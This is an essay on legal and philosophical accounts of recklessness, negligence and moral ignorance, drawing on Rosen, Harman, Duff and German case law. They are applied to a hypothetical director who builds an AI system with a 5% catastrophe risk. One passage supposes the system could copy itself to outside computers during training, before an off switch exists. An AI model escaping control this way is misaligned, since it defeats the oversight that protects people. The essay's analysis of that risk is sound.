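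The requirement of an obvious risk protects some people who failed to look for danger. In 2017 the Court of Appeal quashed the manslaughter conviction of Honey Rose, an optometrist, because the risk of death must be clear at the time of the mistake, and it is not enough that a proper examination would have revealed it. The judges feared that doctors would otherwise be guilty of manslaughter whenever they negligently left out a routine test that would have revealed a fatal condition. But the ruling means that a person who runs fewer tests may be held responsible for fewer obvious risks, unless other people have given her strong and unambiguous warnings.

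The offence also requires a death, so it does not cover a person whose baseless confidence endangers thousands but harms no one, though health and safety law might. The CPS tells prosecutors that they cannot add together the lapses of several medical professionals to make one gross failure. This limit could matter in a large organisation, where many people may each have been a little too confident.

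### Half-acknowledged risks

People who call something safe do not always fully believe it. In R v Parker (1977), the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a man who had broken a telephone in a temper. The court reasoned that if he had not foreseen the damage, he had deliberately closed his mind to the obvious. Two years later, in R v Stephenson, the court explained that a reckless person must at some point have appreciated the risk, even if he then drove it out of his mind.

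Crosby objects that people can suppress only a thought they have had, and Parker may never have thought about the telephone. Crosby suspects that the judges were convicting him for failing to notice a risk he could have noticed. If so, the court was punishing negligence and calling it recklessness. But some people do notice a danger and then avoid thinking about it, and a colleague's memory of a worried remark, or a question crossed out of a report, could help to prove that they did.

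Ferzan's *Opaque Recklessness* (2001) describes a related state of mind, in which people know that their conduct is "risky" or "dangerous" but do not think through why. A driver weaving between lanes might think "this is crazy" without picturing the motorcyclist she could hit. Ferzan argues that opaquely reckless people deserve punishment, and that the law can deter them, because they know enough to decide whether to carry on. She also worries that courts treat them as purely reckless, though they have not considered the danger as fully as a driver who pictures the motorcyclist and keeps weaving.

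The argument is stronger if awareness matters because, as Greenberg suggests in *Awareness and the Recklessness/Negligence Distinction*, a person who is aware of a risk is better placed to respond to it. The driver can slow down without picturing the motorcyclist. A vague sense of danger also gives a person a reason to find out more, so she cannot later say that she believed she was safe.

Hope is easier to classify. In Caldwell, Lord Diplock mentioned a person who sees a risk but trusts that good luck will prevent the harm. Because that person is aware of the risk, he would be reckless even under a purely subjective test, even if he sincerely expects things to turn out well.

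### Testing the director's claim of safety

Anyone who says that precautions have made something safe should be able to say whether the precautions removed the danger or only reduced it, whether they were in place before the danger began, and whether he or she believes that the precautions work or merely hopes so.

If the director stands by her 5% estimate, she accepts that her safeguards have only reduced the danger. If she instead withdraws the estimate and says that a new off switch has eliminated the risk, we could test her belief by asking whether she would build the system for a trivial benefit, such as a slightly better video game. If she would want a cure for cancer, she probably thinks that some risk remains. Williams's question about the baby is a weaker test, because the director's own family is already exposed to the danger and she might simply have accepted a small risk to them.

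The switch comes in time only if engineers install it before the system could first do harm. If the system could copy itself to outside computers during training, installing the switch just before release would be too late, as Merrick's cement was. Tests on the finished system have the same weakness unless the company has already contained it securely, because they can reveal a danger only after it exists.

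She may have good grounds for trusting the switch, for example if it stopped every earlier system and a supplier assured her that the new one used the same design. If the supplier was wrong, she can identify what misled her, as Lord Goff's driver could. But suppose her engineers have told her that nobody knows whether the switch would stop a system this capable, and she replies that they will surely solve the problem in time. Even if she is sincere, she is only hoping that they will, and a jury could find that she knew of the risk.

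## Whether a mistaken moral judgement excuses

Suppose the director has every fact right. The chance of catastrophe is 5%, no rival will build the system if she stops, and the cures will be as good as she expects. Her only mistake is her sincere judgement that the benefits outweigh the risk, and she goes ahead because of it. A court would ignore her opinion and hold her to the same standard as everyone else. Courts that do this may punish some people who don't deserve blame, and philosophers disagree about whether she would be one of them.

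### Two directors

Whether a mistaken moral judgement excuses may depend on the kind of mistake. Imagine two directors who agree on the facts and both go ahead with a system. The average living person has 40 years left. The system has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and otherwise its cures will add ten years to the average life. Each living person therefore loses 2 expected years (0.05 × 40) and gains 9.5 (0.95 × 10). But extinction would also prevent any future generations from existing. Suppose that, on the correct moral theory, a 5% risk of this is as bad as losing another 28 years per living person. The expected harm is then equivalent to losing 30 years per living person, which exceeds the expected gain of 9.5, so both directors act wrongly by going ahead.

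The first director counts the losses of distant strangers, including people not yet born, at a tenth of their true weight. She counts their gains in full because they would pay for the cures. She therefore gives the case against a weight of only about 3.

The second director gives every living person equal weight, including her own children. But philosophers' writing on future generations has convinced her that never being born harms nobody, so she leaves out the 28 years and gives the case against a weight of 2. Some thoughtful people hold this theory of value, though many others reject it.

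### The argument of Rosen and Zimmerman

Zimmerman and the philosopher Gideon Rosen have an argument that could excuse both directors. It begins with ordinary ignorance of fact. In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, Rosen (1999) describes Ed, a walker who unknowingly strays onto private land. If Ed carelessly missed clear signs, he is to blame for not knowing, and so for trespassing. If he watched for signs and still missed them, he is blameless, even though he could have looked up the boundaries at the municipal office. He owed the landowner ordinary prudence, which doesn't require that much research.

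Rosen then turns to a lord in ancient Sumer who buys and sells slaves. The lord knows what he is doing to them, but nobody in his world has ever objected to slavery on principle, and Rosen thinks it would have taken a moral genius to see that it was wrong. If innocent ignorance excuses Ed, it seems unfair not to let it excuse the lord. Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, argues that factual and moral ignorance excuse in the same way. The full argument has five steps:

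1. A person who does wrong while sincerely thinking it permissible is blameworthy only if she is blameworthy for thinking so.
2. Nobody can simply choose what to believe. She can be blameworthy for her belief only because of something she did or failed to do earlier, such as refusing to listen to an objection.
3. That earlier conduct is blameworthy only if she knew at the time that it was wrong. If she thought she was being careful enough, she was acting from ignorance again, and the first step applies to that ignorance too.
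4. The search for blame therefore continues into her past until it reaches something she did while fully aware that she should not do it. Philosophers call this clear-eyed akrasia.
5. Such acts are rare, or at least hard to identify, so most people who sincerely believe they are doing right are blameless, or nobody can be confident that they are to blame.

Zimmerman (2022) reaches a similar conclusion by considering a tragedy to which many people unwittingly contributed. He argues that a person is blameworthy only if, at some point in the history of her behaviour, she knew that she was doing wrong.

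The argument covers mistakes about how much things matter, which both directors made. In another of Rosen's examples, Bonnie elbows a parent with two children into the gutter and takes their taxi in the rain. She knows it is wrong, but thinks their interests don't count for much. Rosen treats her lack of concern as ignorance of the "relative weight" of moral reasons. He adds that a virus had recently changed her values, and that she has since examined the philosophical case for morality with great skill and found it unconvincing. He concludes that she is not to blame.

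Rosen also imagines that President Truman was wrong to order the bombing of Hiroshima, but weighed the moral considerations as carefully as the decision required. He thinks this Truman would be blameless, and the second director could say the same of herself. The first director could compare herself to Rosen's American father of 1952, who saves to send his sons to college but not his daughters. Everyone the father takes seriously agrees with him. If the first director grew up among people who cared only about their own, she might be no more to blame for her discount than he is for his prejudice.

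The claim that people rarely do what they know to be wrong has some support. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, mentions Eric Poehlman, a scientist who altered data and told a court that this had come to seem right to him because people in his laboratory depended on him for their salaries. Walen thinks that callous people who have reflected on and embraced their values probably regard their critics as "sanctimonious fools".

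FitzPatrick replies that people knowingly act badly all the time, and that feeling guilty during the act is good evidence that they know. He gives the example of eating a heaping bowl of chocolate ice cream when he knows perfectly well that he shouldn't, given his cholesterol. His reply answers Rosen's doubt that anyone can identify such acts, but it doesn't help a critic of the two directors, because neither of them feels guilty.

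### Whether blame must begin with a knowing wrong

FitzPatrick mainly objects to the third step. His example is Mr Potter, the rich businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who ruins poor families and considers his methods "permissibly aggressive". FitzPatrick supposes that Potter has heard plenty of criticism and dismissed it as naive. Potter never thought that he was neglecting a duty to listen, so Rosen's argument implies that he is blameless.

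FitzPatrick blames Potter anyway. Nothing in Potter's abilities or surroundings made it unreasonably hard for him to learn better, and he failed to do so because he was arrogant, complacent and self-indulgent. When he studied the stock market, he would never have relied on a single group of analysts with a stake in the answer, so people could reasonably expect him to examine his moral views with some of the same care.

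The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Neil Levy's objection that this expectation is unreasonable. Potter sees no fault in how he treats critics, so from his own point of view he has no reason to change. But Levy's standard has the awkward consequence that the more arrogance closes a person's mind, the less anyone may expect of him.

On FitzPatrick's view, the first director is to blame if she reached her discount as Potter reached his views, by brushing critics aside. But some people think carefully and still reach false moral views. Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, imagines a ruthless businessman whose brother criticises his methods. The criticism bothers him, and he discusses it at length with his brother and others before deciding that economic progress always has casualties and that he serves the economy by maximising profits. Harman thinks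 that many real businesspeople have reached false views as responsibly as this, and that FitzPatrick is wrong to suppose that only unusually hard moral questions mislead careful people. FitzPatrick's objection would not apply to this businessman, or to the second director if she has been equally careful.

### Whether knowing the facts is enough for blame

Harman rejects the first step. In her version of the arsenic case, Anne puts cyanide in Bill's coffee, thinking it is sugar. Anne is blameless, but she doesn't know the facts that make her act wrong, whereas a slaveholder knows that he is enslaving people. Anne's case therefore supports the principle that people are excused if they are blamelessly ignorant of such facts, but not the further principle Rosen needs, that people are excused if they know the facts but blamelessly fail to see that the act is wrong.

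Against Rosen, Harman proposes that people have a moral duty to believe the moral truths relevant to their actions, and that they are often blameworthy for failing to do so, however carefully they thought. One possible explanation is the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's view that an act is blameworthy if it results from caring too little about what in fact matters morally. On this view, a person must care about the things that make acts right or wrong, such as other people's suffering, and not only want to do the right thing. Harman suggests that a false moral belief can itself be a way of caring too little.

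In one of Harman's examples, a man from a Mafia family kills a shop owner who won't pay for protection. He believes that he owes deep loyalty to his own group and nothing to outsiders. He knows that other people disagree, but thinks they have been tricked into a false sense of duty. Harman accepts that the man was unlucky to grow up in circumstances that made him, in some respects, a bad person, but she still blames him.

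Many people find this unfair. FitzPatrick argues that people deserve the harsh treatment that comes with blame only if others could reasonably have expected them to do better. Matthew Talbert, who sides with Harman, replies that a wrongdoer can express contempt for her victims even if her moral ignorance is not her fault, and that they can fairly blame her for it. The two may be talking about different things. Resentment is a response to someone's attitude, and it can make sense even if that person could not have known better. A prison sentence is harsh treatment on any view, so FitzPatrick's objection is stronger against punishment than against resentment.

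The first director is an easy case for Harman and Arpaly, because counting strangers' deaths at a tenth is caring too little about them. Duff would probably see practical indifference in it too. The second director is harder to classify. Harman notes that what counts as caring about the right things depends on which moral theory is true. If the loss of future generations matters, the second director cares too little about it, but if it doesn't, she does not. Her critics therefore can't show that she cares too little without first showing that her theory is false. Harman blames the careful businessman and would probably blame the second director too. But a person who would have stopped the project if she had found a better argument seems to have reasoned badly, not to have cared too little, and it is hard to resent her as one resents the man from the Mafia.

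### How closely the law should follow

In *Ignorance of Law*, the legal philosopher Douglas Husak (2016) argues that not knowing the law should usually be a complete excuse, which would bring the criminal law nearer to Rosen's position. He relies on the presumptions that the criminal law should conform to morality and that mistakes of law and mistakes of fact should have the same effect. In his view, only people who act against their own judgement are fully culpable. If Parliament made it a crime to take a risk like the director's, and she broke that law sincerely believing she was doing nothing wrong, Husak's approach would favour excusing her or at least reducing her punishment.

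*Excusing Mistakes of Law* rejects the second presumption. It accepts that courts sometimes do and should excuse people for not knowing the law, but holds that mistakes of law should excuse less readily than mistakes of fact. *Is Akrasia Necessary for Culpability?* (2018) finds a tension in Husak's view, because he also thinks that culpability depends on how people respond to reasons. People can respond badly to a reason by giving it too little weight, so it is unclear why only those who weigh the reasons correctly and then ignore the result should be fully culpable.

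If misjudging the weight of reasons makes a person culpable, a court needs a way to measure how culpable. In *Too Objective for Culpability?*, Sarch (2023) compares the weights a person gave to the reasons for and against an act with the weights the law should recognise, on the facts as that person saw them. Suppose a thief steals a car from someone he hates. The correct weights are 1 for the theft and 10 against. The thief gives it 20 for, because he wants to hurt the owner, and 2 against, because his only concern is being caught. His total error is 19 + 8 = 27. Sarch thinks this figure is too high, since stealing a car is much less serious than the hatred behind it. Sarch would count only the smallest error that could have led an otherwise law-abiding person to commit the theft, which is just over 9 because the correct weights differ by 9.

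The same method gives these results for the two directors:

| | Case for going ahead | Case against | Total error | Smallest error that would explain the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 9.5 | 30 | – | – |
| First director | 9.5 | 3 | 27 | Just over 20.5 |
| Second director | 9.5 | 2 | 28 | Just over 20.5 |

Walen objects that Sarch's method measures how wrong the act was rather than how culpable the person was, because it largely disregards the actual quality of her will. Sarch answers that the method never attributes more ill will to a person than she had, and attributes none unless some ill will helped cause the act.

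The directors' scores support Walen. Sarch's method rates the two directors equally, although the first places little value on strangers' lives and the second does not. Counting the total error doesn't help, because it gives the second director a slightly worse score. Both calculations measure how far each director's weights were from the correct ones, but they don't account for why she got them wrong. Sarch might say that the second director is not culpable because she bears no ill will, but the method defines a lack of regard for others as misjudging the weight of reasons, which she did.

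A court might still prefer Sarch's method for deciding guilt. Sarch wants to explain why criminal law mostly ignores motives at that stage. Judges can consider motives at sentencing, so the first director could receive a longer sentence for her contempt for strangers than the second would for an error of reasoning, though both would be convicted of the same offence.

### Reasonable disagreement

FitzPatrick would not blame everyone who gets a moral question wrong. Suppose a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, disagrees with a deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong even if their results are good. Each may be sure that the other is mistaken, but if both have thought about the issue honestly, neither has grounds to blame the other for missing an obvious truth. Their disagreement is reasonable, whereas Potter is culpably ignorant. FitzPatrick admits that he has no general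 rule for telling reasonable disagreement from culpable ignorance, and Harman's careful businessman shows how difficult that can be.

The cases of the two directors suggest testing whether a person applies her view consistently. The first director discounts what strangers would lose but not what they would pay for, and no recognisable theory of value explains the difference. The second director's theory applies to her own unborn descendants as much as to anyone else's. Consistency doesn't prove that a view is reasonable, since the man from the Mafia may be consistent too, but an inconsistency that favours the person who holds the view counts against the view.

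If the second director's theory is reasonable, that might excuse her for believing it but not for acting on it. A doctor with a thoughtful but controversial view about when a painful life stops being worth living can defend it in a journal, but she may not use it to decide whether an unconscious patient who never held it should live. The second director would apply her theory to eight billion people, most of whom have never heard of it.

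### Doubt about one's own moral view

Both directors have been certain so far, but a person who knows that thoughtful people reject her theory may suspect they are right. Harman describes Alice, who puts a white powder in Bob's coffee, thinking it equally likely to be sugar or cyanide. Alice doesn't know it is cyanide, but that doesn't excuse her, because she knows she might be poisoning him. Rosen has conceded this. Harman argues that, likewise, someone who does wrong while unsure whether it is wrong may be blameworthy simply for going ahead, even if she can't be blamed for being unsure.

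The philosopher Alexander Guerrero bases a duty of caution on cases like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he relies on the moral principle that people should show restraint when they are uncertain about the harm they might do. Husak also makes an exception for people who consciously disregard a substantial risk that their conduct is wrong. He thinks they are partly responsible for it, and they would be reckless about morality much as other people are reckless about facts. A director who privately suspected that her critics were right would therefore lose much of the protection that Rosen and Husak offer.

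But if the second director delays, people will die of diseases that her system would have cured, so delaying might also be wrong. Harman allows that a person in moral doubt may be blameless if she has no option that she is sure is permissible.

The director could then compare the stakes on each side. If her theory is right, going ahead gains 7.5 years per living person (9.5 − 2). If it is wrong, going ahead loses 20.5 years (30 − 9.5). She would have to be more than about 73% sure of her theory (20.5 ÷ 28) for going ahead to have the better expected result. The calculation assumes that a single scale can measure what matters under rival moral theories, which many philosophers doubt. It also leaves out the objection that nobody agreed to the risk. But it shows that she would need to do more than think her theory more likely right than wrong, since at 60% confidence she would still expect to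 do more harm than good.

A duty of caution that depends on doubt seems to exempt dogmatic people, since someone who never questions her theory has no doubts to act on. FitzPatrick's account partly solves this problem. If the second director had not taken seriously the objections of the many careful philosophers who reject her theory, and was certain of it as a result, FitzPatrick could blame her for overconfidence, as he blames Potter. He would find it much harder to blame her if she had studied those objections for years and was still certain.

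## Recklessness as practical indifference

Harman and Arpaly hold that people are blameworthy for caring too little about what matters, even if they sincerely think they are doing right. Duff had already built a theory of criminal recklessness on a similar idea in 1990. The standard account requires a reckless person to be aware of the risk. Duff instead locates the fault in practical indifference, a lack of concern for others that shows in the action itself, and treats awareness as only the clearest sign of it. Although the director admits that she knew of the risk, Duff's account still affects how much it helps her to say that she agonised over the risk, or that she trusted it would never come to anything.

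### Choosing a risk or not caring about it

Duff starts from harm that people know they will cause but do not aim at. Suppose a factory owner knows that her waste will poison a village well, and dumps it anyway to save money. She is fully responsible for the poisoning, and there are two ways to explain why. On the choice view, she is responsible because she knew that the villagers' safety was up to her and chose to poison them. On the attitude view, it is because she showed that she was quite willing to save money even if it meant poisoning them.

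The two views agree about the factory owner but disagree about people who fail to notice a danger. On the choice view, recklessness requires awareness, because nobody can choose to take a risk they don't know about. On the attitude view it may not, because what people overlook can also show how little they care.

Defenders of the choice view object that a person can't be indifferent to a risk that never occurred to him. Duff thinks this objection mistakes indifference for a feeling that accompanies the action. Awareness isn't an inner event either, since a driver who slows down for a sharp bend is aware of it even if she is thinking about her dinner. If someone had asked Caldwell, as he set fire to the hotel, whether he realised that he might kill somebody, his answer, whether "Of course I do" or "Good heavens, I didn't notice", would have shown whether he was aware of the danger, whatever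 had been passing through his mind. Duff argues that people likewise recognise indifference from what a person does, not by guessing at his feelings.

### What a person fails to notice

Duff's main example is a Scottish murder case, Miller and Denovan. Two young men robbed a man, and one of them, Miller, hit him on the head with a piece of wood hard enough to kill him. Miller may have been so intent on the robbery that he never realised the blow could kill. If so, the choice view implies that he was not reckless about his victim's life. Duff thinks he plainly was, because hitting someone that hard without noticing the danger shows that he cared nothing for the man's life.

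In a gentler example, a bridegroom misses his wedding because he forgets it while in the pub with his friends. On the standard account he was merely forgetful, which is less serious than knowingly staying away. Duff doubts that this would console the bride, because the groom could not have forgotten the wedding if he had cared about her at all, unless some emergency had distracted him.

Other people overlook obvious dangers without being indifferent. Faulkner, a sailor, went into his ship's spirit room to steal rum, lit a match to see, and started a fire that destroyed the ship. He would have seen the danger if he had thought for a moment, but Duff calls him grossly negligent, not reckless. Faulkner was absorbed in the theft, and the fire threatened his own life too, which makes it easier to believe that he didn't notice the danger. Duff would not call the girl in Elliott v C reckless either.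 She was 14 and of limited intelligence, and she burned down a shed without realising the danger. She would not have realised it even if she had thought about it, but the courts convicted her under the Caldwell test.

The harm was more closely connected with what the defendant meant to do in Miller's case than in Faulkner's. Miller meant to injure his victim badly, which almost inevitably endangers life, whereas Faulkner only meant to steal some rum. Caldwell meant to damage a building, so Duff doesn't think the fire alone proves he was reckless about the guests.

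Duff suggests that jurors ask what, other than indifference, could explain how a person who acted this way missed the risk. The weakness of this question is that jurors might convict someone just because they couldn't think of another explanation. Duff gives some himself, such as a driver's sudden shock or the distraction of a parent who misses the early signs of a child's illness. Jurors who have never panicked at the wheel might still fail to imagine how panic affects a driver's attention.

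### Beliefs that a person is about to act on

Duff extends the argument from people who overlook a risk to people who wrongly believe there is none. In Morgan the House of Lords accepted that an honest belief in a woman's consent, however unreasonable, was a defence to rape. Duff thinks the decision was wrong. He begins with the case of a man who thinks that a woman probably consents but realises that she may not.

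This man might compare himself to a roofer who throws down debris, aware that somebody could be passing below but thinking it unlikely. If the debris hits someone, Duff thinks it harsh to convict the roofer of the same offence as someone who expected to cause injury. He calls the roofer "consciously negligent". Getting rid of rubbish is innocent, and the presence of a passer-by is incidental to it. But in Duff's view consent is not incidental to sex, because sex without it is a different kind of act. A man who takes a chance on consent treats the woman's wishes as a detail, and this contempt for her is what makes rape so serious.

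The airmen in Morgan claimed to have been sure that the woman consented, but they relied on her husband's story while she was resisting. Duff distinguishes between a belief that is reasonable for an onlooker and one that is reasonable for someone about to act on it. An onlooker might ask only how plausible the husband's story was, but a man who intended to have sex with her had to pay attention to what she was expressing. If he discounted it because of something another man had told him, he showed disregard for her in forming the belief and acting on it, even though he had no doubts.

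The same distinction applies to estimates of risk. An economist with no part in the director's project might read a few forecasts, write down 5% and move on. If the director does the same when she intends to expose eight billion people to the danger, she shows how little she cares whether the figure is right. On the standard account, a careless estimate can still protect her, because the court judges her by the risk she believed she was taking. Duff would ask whether she reached the low figure because she didn't care.

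Her project is not quite like any of Duff's examples. Unlike Miller, she doesn't attack anyone. But the abilities that might let her system cure cancer may also make it hard to control, so the danger isn't an accident of circumstance, as it is when a passer-by happens to be under the roof. She is setting out to build a very powerful system, so she can't treat its power as a side issue.

### The director who lies awake

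Feeling terrible about a risk is not enough for acquittal on Duff's account, because he separates feelings from practical attitudes. A person can be unmoved by someone else's misfortune without wronging them, and that is not a matter for the law. Conversely, an arsonist who hopes everyone gets out, and feels bad about endangering them, has still set fire to a building with people inside.

The director could be both sincerely anguished and practically indifferent. Suppose she lies awake thinking about the 5% and talks about it movingly in interviews, but keeps to the schedule she would have followed if the figure had been zero. Her distress is real, but it doesn't change what happens to other people. A director who feels quite calm but delays the launch by a year, pays outsiders to look for flaws and gives them the power to stop her shows more concern in Duff's sense.

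The calm director may be less likely to count as reckless under Duff's account than under the standard one. On the standard account, she is reckless if a 5% risk of catastrophe is still unjustified after everything she has done. Duff's general test asks whether her conduct displayed a "seriously culpable" practical indifference to the people she endangered, and a jury might hesitate to find that in someone who had given up so much to protect them. But she could still be reckless under his account, because Duff thinks that knowingly creating an unreasonable risk is usually the plainest way to show indifference, and that it is no defence to have thought the risk reasonable.

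### Endorsing a risk

In *Two Models of Criminal Fault*, Duff (2019) repeats his earlier argument that the standard account gives awareness too much importance. He also argues that the account is too broad, because it puts people with quite different faults into one category.

*Two Models of Criminal Fault* illustrates the second complaint with two people, Alan and Beryl, who both count as reckless on the standard account. Lord Hailsham's phrase in Morgan about "not caring" fits Alan well but Beryl badly, because she thinks the harm probably won't happen and hopes it won't. Duff wonders whether "reckless" is the right word for people like her and suggests "advertent negligence", meaning negligence by someone who knows about the risk. This generalizes his earlier point about the roofer.

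The later account replaces indifference with endorsement. On this view, a reckless person accepts the risk as worth taking to achieve her goal, whereas a merely negligent person takes it because she hasn't noticed it. When the negligent person finds out, she is pained even if nobody got hurt, because she would not have thought the risk worth taking.

Someone can endorse a harm and still have a good deal of conscience. Duff observes that to see a harm as a price is to see it as a reason against acting, though perhaps not a strong enough one. People who care even less might not see it as a price at all. The director at least weighed other people's lives, which is more than Miller did. But she must have given them enough weight, and the fact that she weighed them doesn't show that she did.

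### Acceptance and trust in German law

Duff's newer account draws on German law, which has no category of recklessness. *Developments in German Criminal Law* (Davaanyam, Wolff and Khalaf, 2021) explains that the German criminal code recognises only intention and negligence, and that negligence is criminal only where a statute expressly says so. German courts must therefore place people who knowingly take risks in one category or the other. Someone who realises that harm may follow, and accepts this, has *dolus eventualis*, or conditional intent, which has the same legal consequences as any other intention. Someone who realises that harm may follow but trusts that it will not is consciously negligent.

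Causing death by negligence carries a maximum sentence of five years, whereas murder carries a mandatory life sentence.

A headnote in the online law journal HRRS summarises how the courts distinguish conditional intent from conscious negligence. To have conditional intent, a person must recognise the harm as possible and not entirely remote, and must accept it. Resigning himself to the possibility is enough, even if he does not want the harm to happen. To be only consciously negligent, he must be unwilling to accept the harm and must earnestly trust, not just vaguely hope, that it will not happen. Judges decide between the two by considering his personality and all the important circumstances of the act.

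The classic example of an unwanted result is the leather strap case, which the Federal Court of Justice decided in 1955. Two men planned to rob an acquaintance. They thought of choking him with a leather strap until he passed out, but rejected the idea because it might kill him, and decided to use a sandbag instead. During the robbery the sandbag burst, and they choked him with the strap after all. Afterwards they tried to revive him, but he was dead. The court held that they had killed him intentionally. They would much rather have left him alive, but they were not willing to give up the robbery and had accepted that he might die.

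The robbers had recognised the danger, taken it seriously enough to change their plan, and been horrified by the result. None of this helped them, because they went ahead when the safer method failed. A developer who promises to stop if a certain test fails, but launches anyway after it fails, would be in a similar position, and her earlier promise would prove that she understood the danger.

### A race through Berlin

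German courts had more trouble with two men who raced through the middle of Berlin. On the evening of 31 January 2016, they met by chance at a red light on the Kurfürstendamm, a busy shopping street, and agreed by gestures and revving to race. They drove about 3.4 kilometres, running several red lights. One of them, H, entered a junction on red at 160 km/h or more, where the limit was 50. A building and an advertising column blocked his view. He hit and killed a man who was driving through on a green light.

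In 2017 the Berlin Regional Court convicted both racers of murder, the first German court to do so in such a case. Davaanyam and colleagues describe how scholars disagreed about the verdict. Supporters argued that nobody can cross a blind junction at that speed and earnestly trust that it will be empty, and two of them compared it to Russian roulette. Opponents replied that someone who expects to win a race also expects to reach the finish. They added that the drivers had already run several red lights without an accident, and that a crash would have endangered their own lives too. After the crash, H kept asking how this could have happened, which suggests that he had not expected it.

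The Federal Court of Justice quashed the convictions in 2018. The Regional Court had found that the drivers accepted a fatal crash as they entered the junction, but also that by then they could no longer have reacted. On those findings, their acceptance came too late to have guided their conduct. The Regional Court had also assumed, without evidence, that people in powerful cars feel as safe as if they were in a tank. That assumption was hard to reconcile with its view that the drivers had accepted serious injury to the passenger in one of the cars.

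At the retrial in 2019, a different chamber of the Regional Court placed the decision earlier, while the men could still have braked, and convicted them again. It found that they had recognised the danger to themselves but thought it small, and had accepted it in order to go on racing. In June 2020 the Federal Court of Justice upheld H's conviction, reasoning that he knew he could win only by raising the risk to the maximum and putting his doubts aside. The other driver's car had not hit the victim's, and nothing showed that the two men had jointly decided to kill, so the court overturned his conviction and ordered a third trial for him.

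Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected H's complaint and noted that the objective danger of the driving is only an indication of intent (BVerfG, *Erfolglose Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen eine Verurteilung wegen Mordes im „Ku'damm-Raser-Fall“*, 2022).

H certainly accepted a very high risk of killing someone, but the 2020 judgment has a weak point, because this alone does not show that he accepted the death. Every consciously negligent person knows about the danger he creates and goes ahead anyway. If accepting the danger were the same as accepting the death, nobody could be merely negligent about a risk he had noticed. The judges therefore needed a further reason to believe that H had resigned himself to the death. The extreme speed and the blocked view supply one, since they left him almost no basis for trusting that nobody would die. The same inference would be far less safe if the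 risk were much smaller.

### "I judged it worth it" and "I trusted it would not happen"

On Duff's later account, the honest judgement that the director offers as a defence comes close to a confession. He defines a reckless person as one who accepts a risk as worth taking for the sake of her project, and the director says she did exactly that. However, she has admitted only to the attitude, not to the offence. A surgeon who recommends a dangerous operation also thinks the risk worth taking, and if he is right he has done nothing wrong. The court could convict the director on her statement only if it also found the risk unjustified.

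She would often do better to say she trusted that the catastrophe would not happen. The table covers cases where the risk was obvious and unjustified and the harm followed.

| What the person says truthfully | Standard account | Duff | German law |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I saw the risk and judged it worth taking." | Reckless | Reckless | Conditional intent, if he accepted the harm itself |
| "I saw the risk but trusted it would not happen." | Reckless | Perhaps only advertently negligent | Consciously negligent, if the trust was earnest |
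| "I never noticed the risk." | Negligent | Reckless if he missed it because he did not care | Negligent |

This trust is hard to reconcile with a 5% estimate. Most people who board a plane know that it could crash but trust that it won't, because the chance is minute and they know how much work goes into preventing it. Few would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, and those who did would more naturally say they had decided to risk it. To claim earnest trust, the director has to explain what she was relying on that the 5% estimate doesn't already include.

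Her best argument is that a catastrophe would defeat her whole purpose. The men with the leather strap could still rob their victim after killing him, but the director gets no cures if everyone dies. She could say that she accepted a gamble but never the catastrophe. The comparison with Russian roulette is a fair reply, because someone who pulls the trigger has left a life to chance even if they desperately want the chamber to be empty. Duff's later account also makes her argument less useful than it would be in Germany, since he holds that a reckless person endorses the risk rather than the harm.

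The fact that she would die too is another possible sign of trust, as it was for Faulkner. The Federal Court of Justice dealt with a similar argument from H. Its *Zur Bedeutung der Eigengefährdung für das Vorliegen von bedingtem Tötungsvorsatz* (2020) explains that a person can accept one kind of accident while trusting that another, more dangerous to himself, will not happen. For example, a driver in a heavy car might accept a collision with a small one but trust that he won't meet a lorry. The director can't make that distinction, because a catastrophe that killed everybody would kill her too. Her own exposure is therefore better evidence of trust than H's was, but it isn't conclusive, because people knowingly risk their lives for things they want badly enough.

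Another problem with grading people by their trust is that a director who acknowledges the danger, publishes a figure for it and defends her decision may be judged more at fault than one who has talked herself into believing that everything will be fine. Duff's discussion of Morgan offers a way to avoid this. If the second director trusts her system only because she never bothered to check whether she should, the trust itself shows indifference and ought not to reduce her fault.

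### Objections to Duff

Greenberg argues that Duff's later account can't cover people who are unaware of a risk. To endorse a risk is to respond to it, and nobody can respond to a fact they don't know. Suppose I am hammering and might smash through your wall, but I stop because the doorbell rings. I have done the right thing, but I can't have responded to the danger if I didn't know about it. Likewise, Miller can't have accepted the risk of death as worth taking if he never noticed it.

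Greenberg thinks that Duff confuses caring too little about a harm in general with accepting it on a particular occasion. If I tell an embarrassing story about my partner and fail to see how uncomfortable she is, that may show that I don't care enough about her discomfort in general, but it doesn't follow that I accepted it on this occasion. Miller's blow may show that he cared little for other people's lives, but that is a different fault from deciding that this man's death was worth risking. The objection seems right about the word "endorsement". It is weaker against the 1990 account, which required only indifference.

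Greenberg argues against that account that indifference and mere inattention become hard to tell apart when lives are at stake. If a lapse of attention might kill someone, failing to pay attention when I am able to seems as serious as not caring. Duff, for example, excuses Faulkner from recklessness because he was absorbed in stealing, but if men had been asleep on board, being too absorbed to think of them would look very much like not caring about them. The girl in Elliott v C is easier to excuse because she lacked the ability to see the danger, but the standard account can also consider that.

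Neither objection helps the director, because both concern people who fail to notice a risk. Greenberg's own explanation of why awareness matters is that someone who knows about a risk has an extra opportunity to respond to it. The director had that opportunity for months, which makes her position worse. Greenberg mentions a building foreman who knows his site is unsafe and reluctantly keeps the work going to meet a deadline. He doesn't intend the danger and may hate it, but he had the chance to stop and did not take it.

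Simons defends a related kind of fault, which he calls culpable indifference. Sam and Ruth probably show it when concern for their social standing persuades them that they would hear a splash. Any such fault raises the worry that courts would punish people for having bad characters. Simons answers that the indifference must be connected with the criminal act itself. If the director is known to be ruthless towards business partners, that should count against her only if the same ruthlessness helps explain why she ran this risk.

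This worry does apply to people who are aware of a risk, and it has come up in German courts. *Two Models of Criminal Fault* describes a 1988 case in which a man who knew he had HIV, and whom others had warned about infecting people, had unprotected sex with partners he did not warn. Nobody could prove that he had infected any of them, so the question was whether he had attempted to. The Federal Court of Justice held that a court must find both that he knew of the danger and that he accepted the harm, but that it could treat his character, his past life and the seriousness of the risk as evidence of acceptance. Duff reports the fear that such evidence ends up replacing the acceptance it is meant to prove, so that judges in effect convict people for their bad character or for taking a big enough risk.

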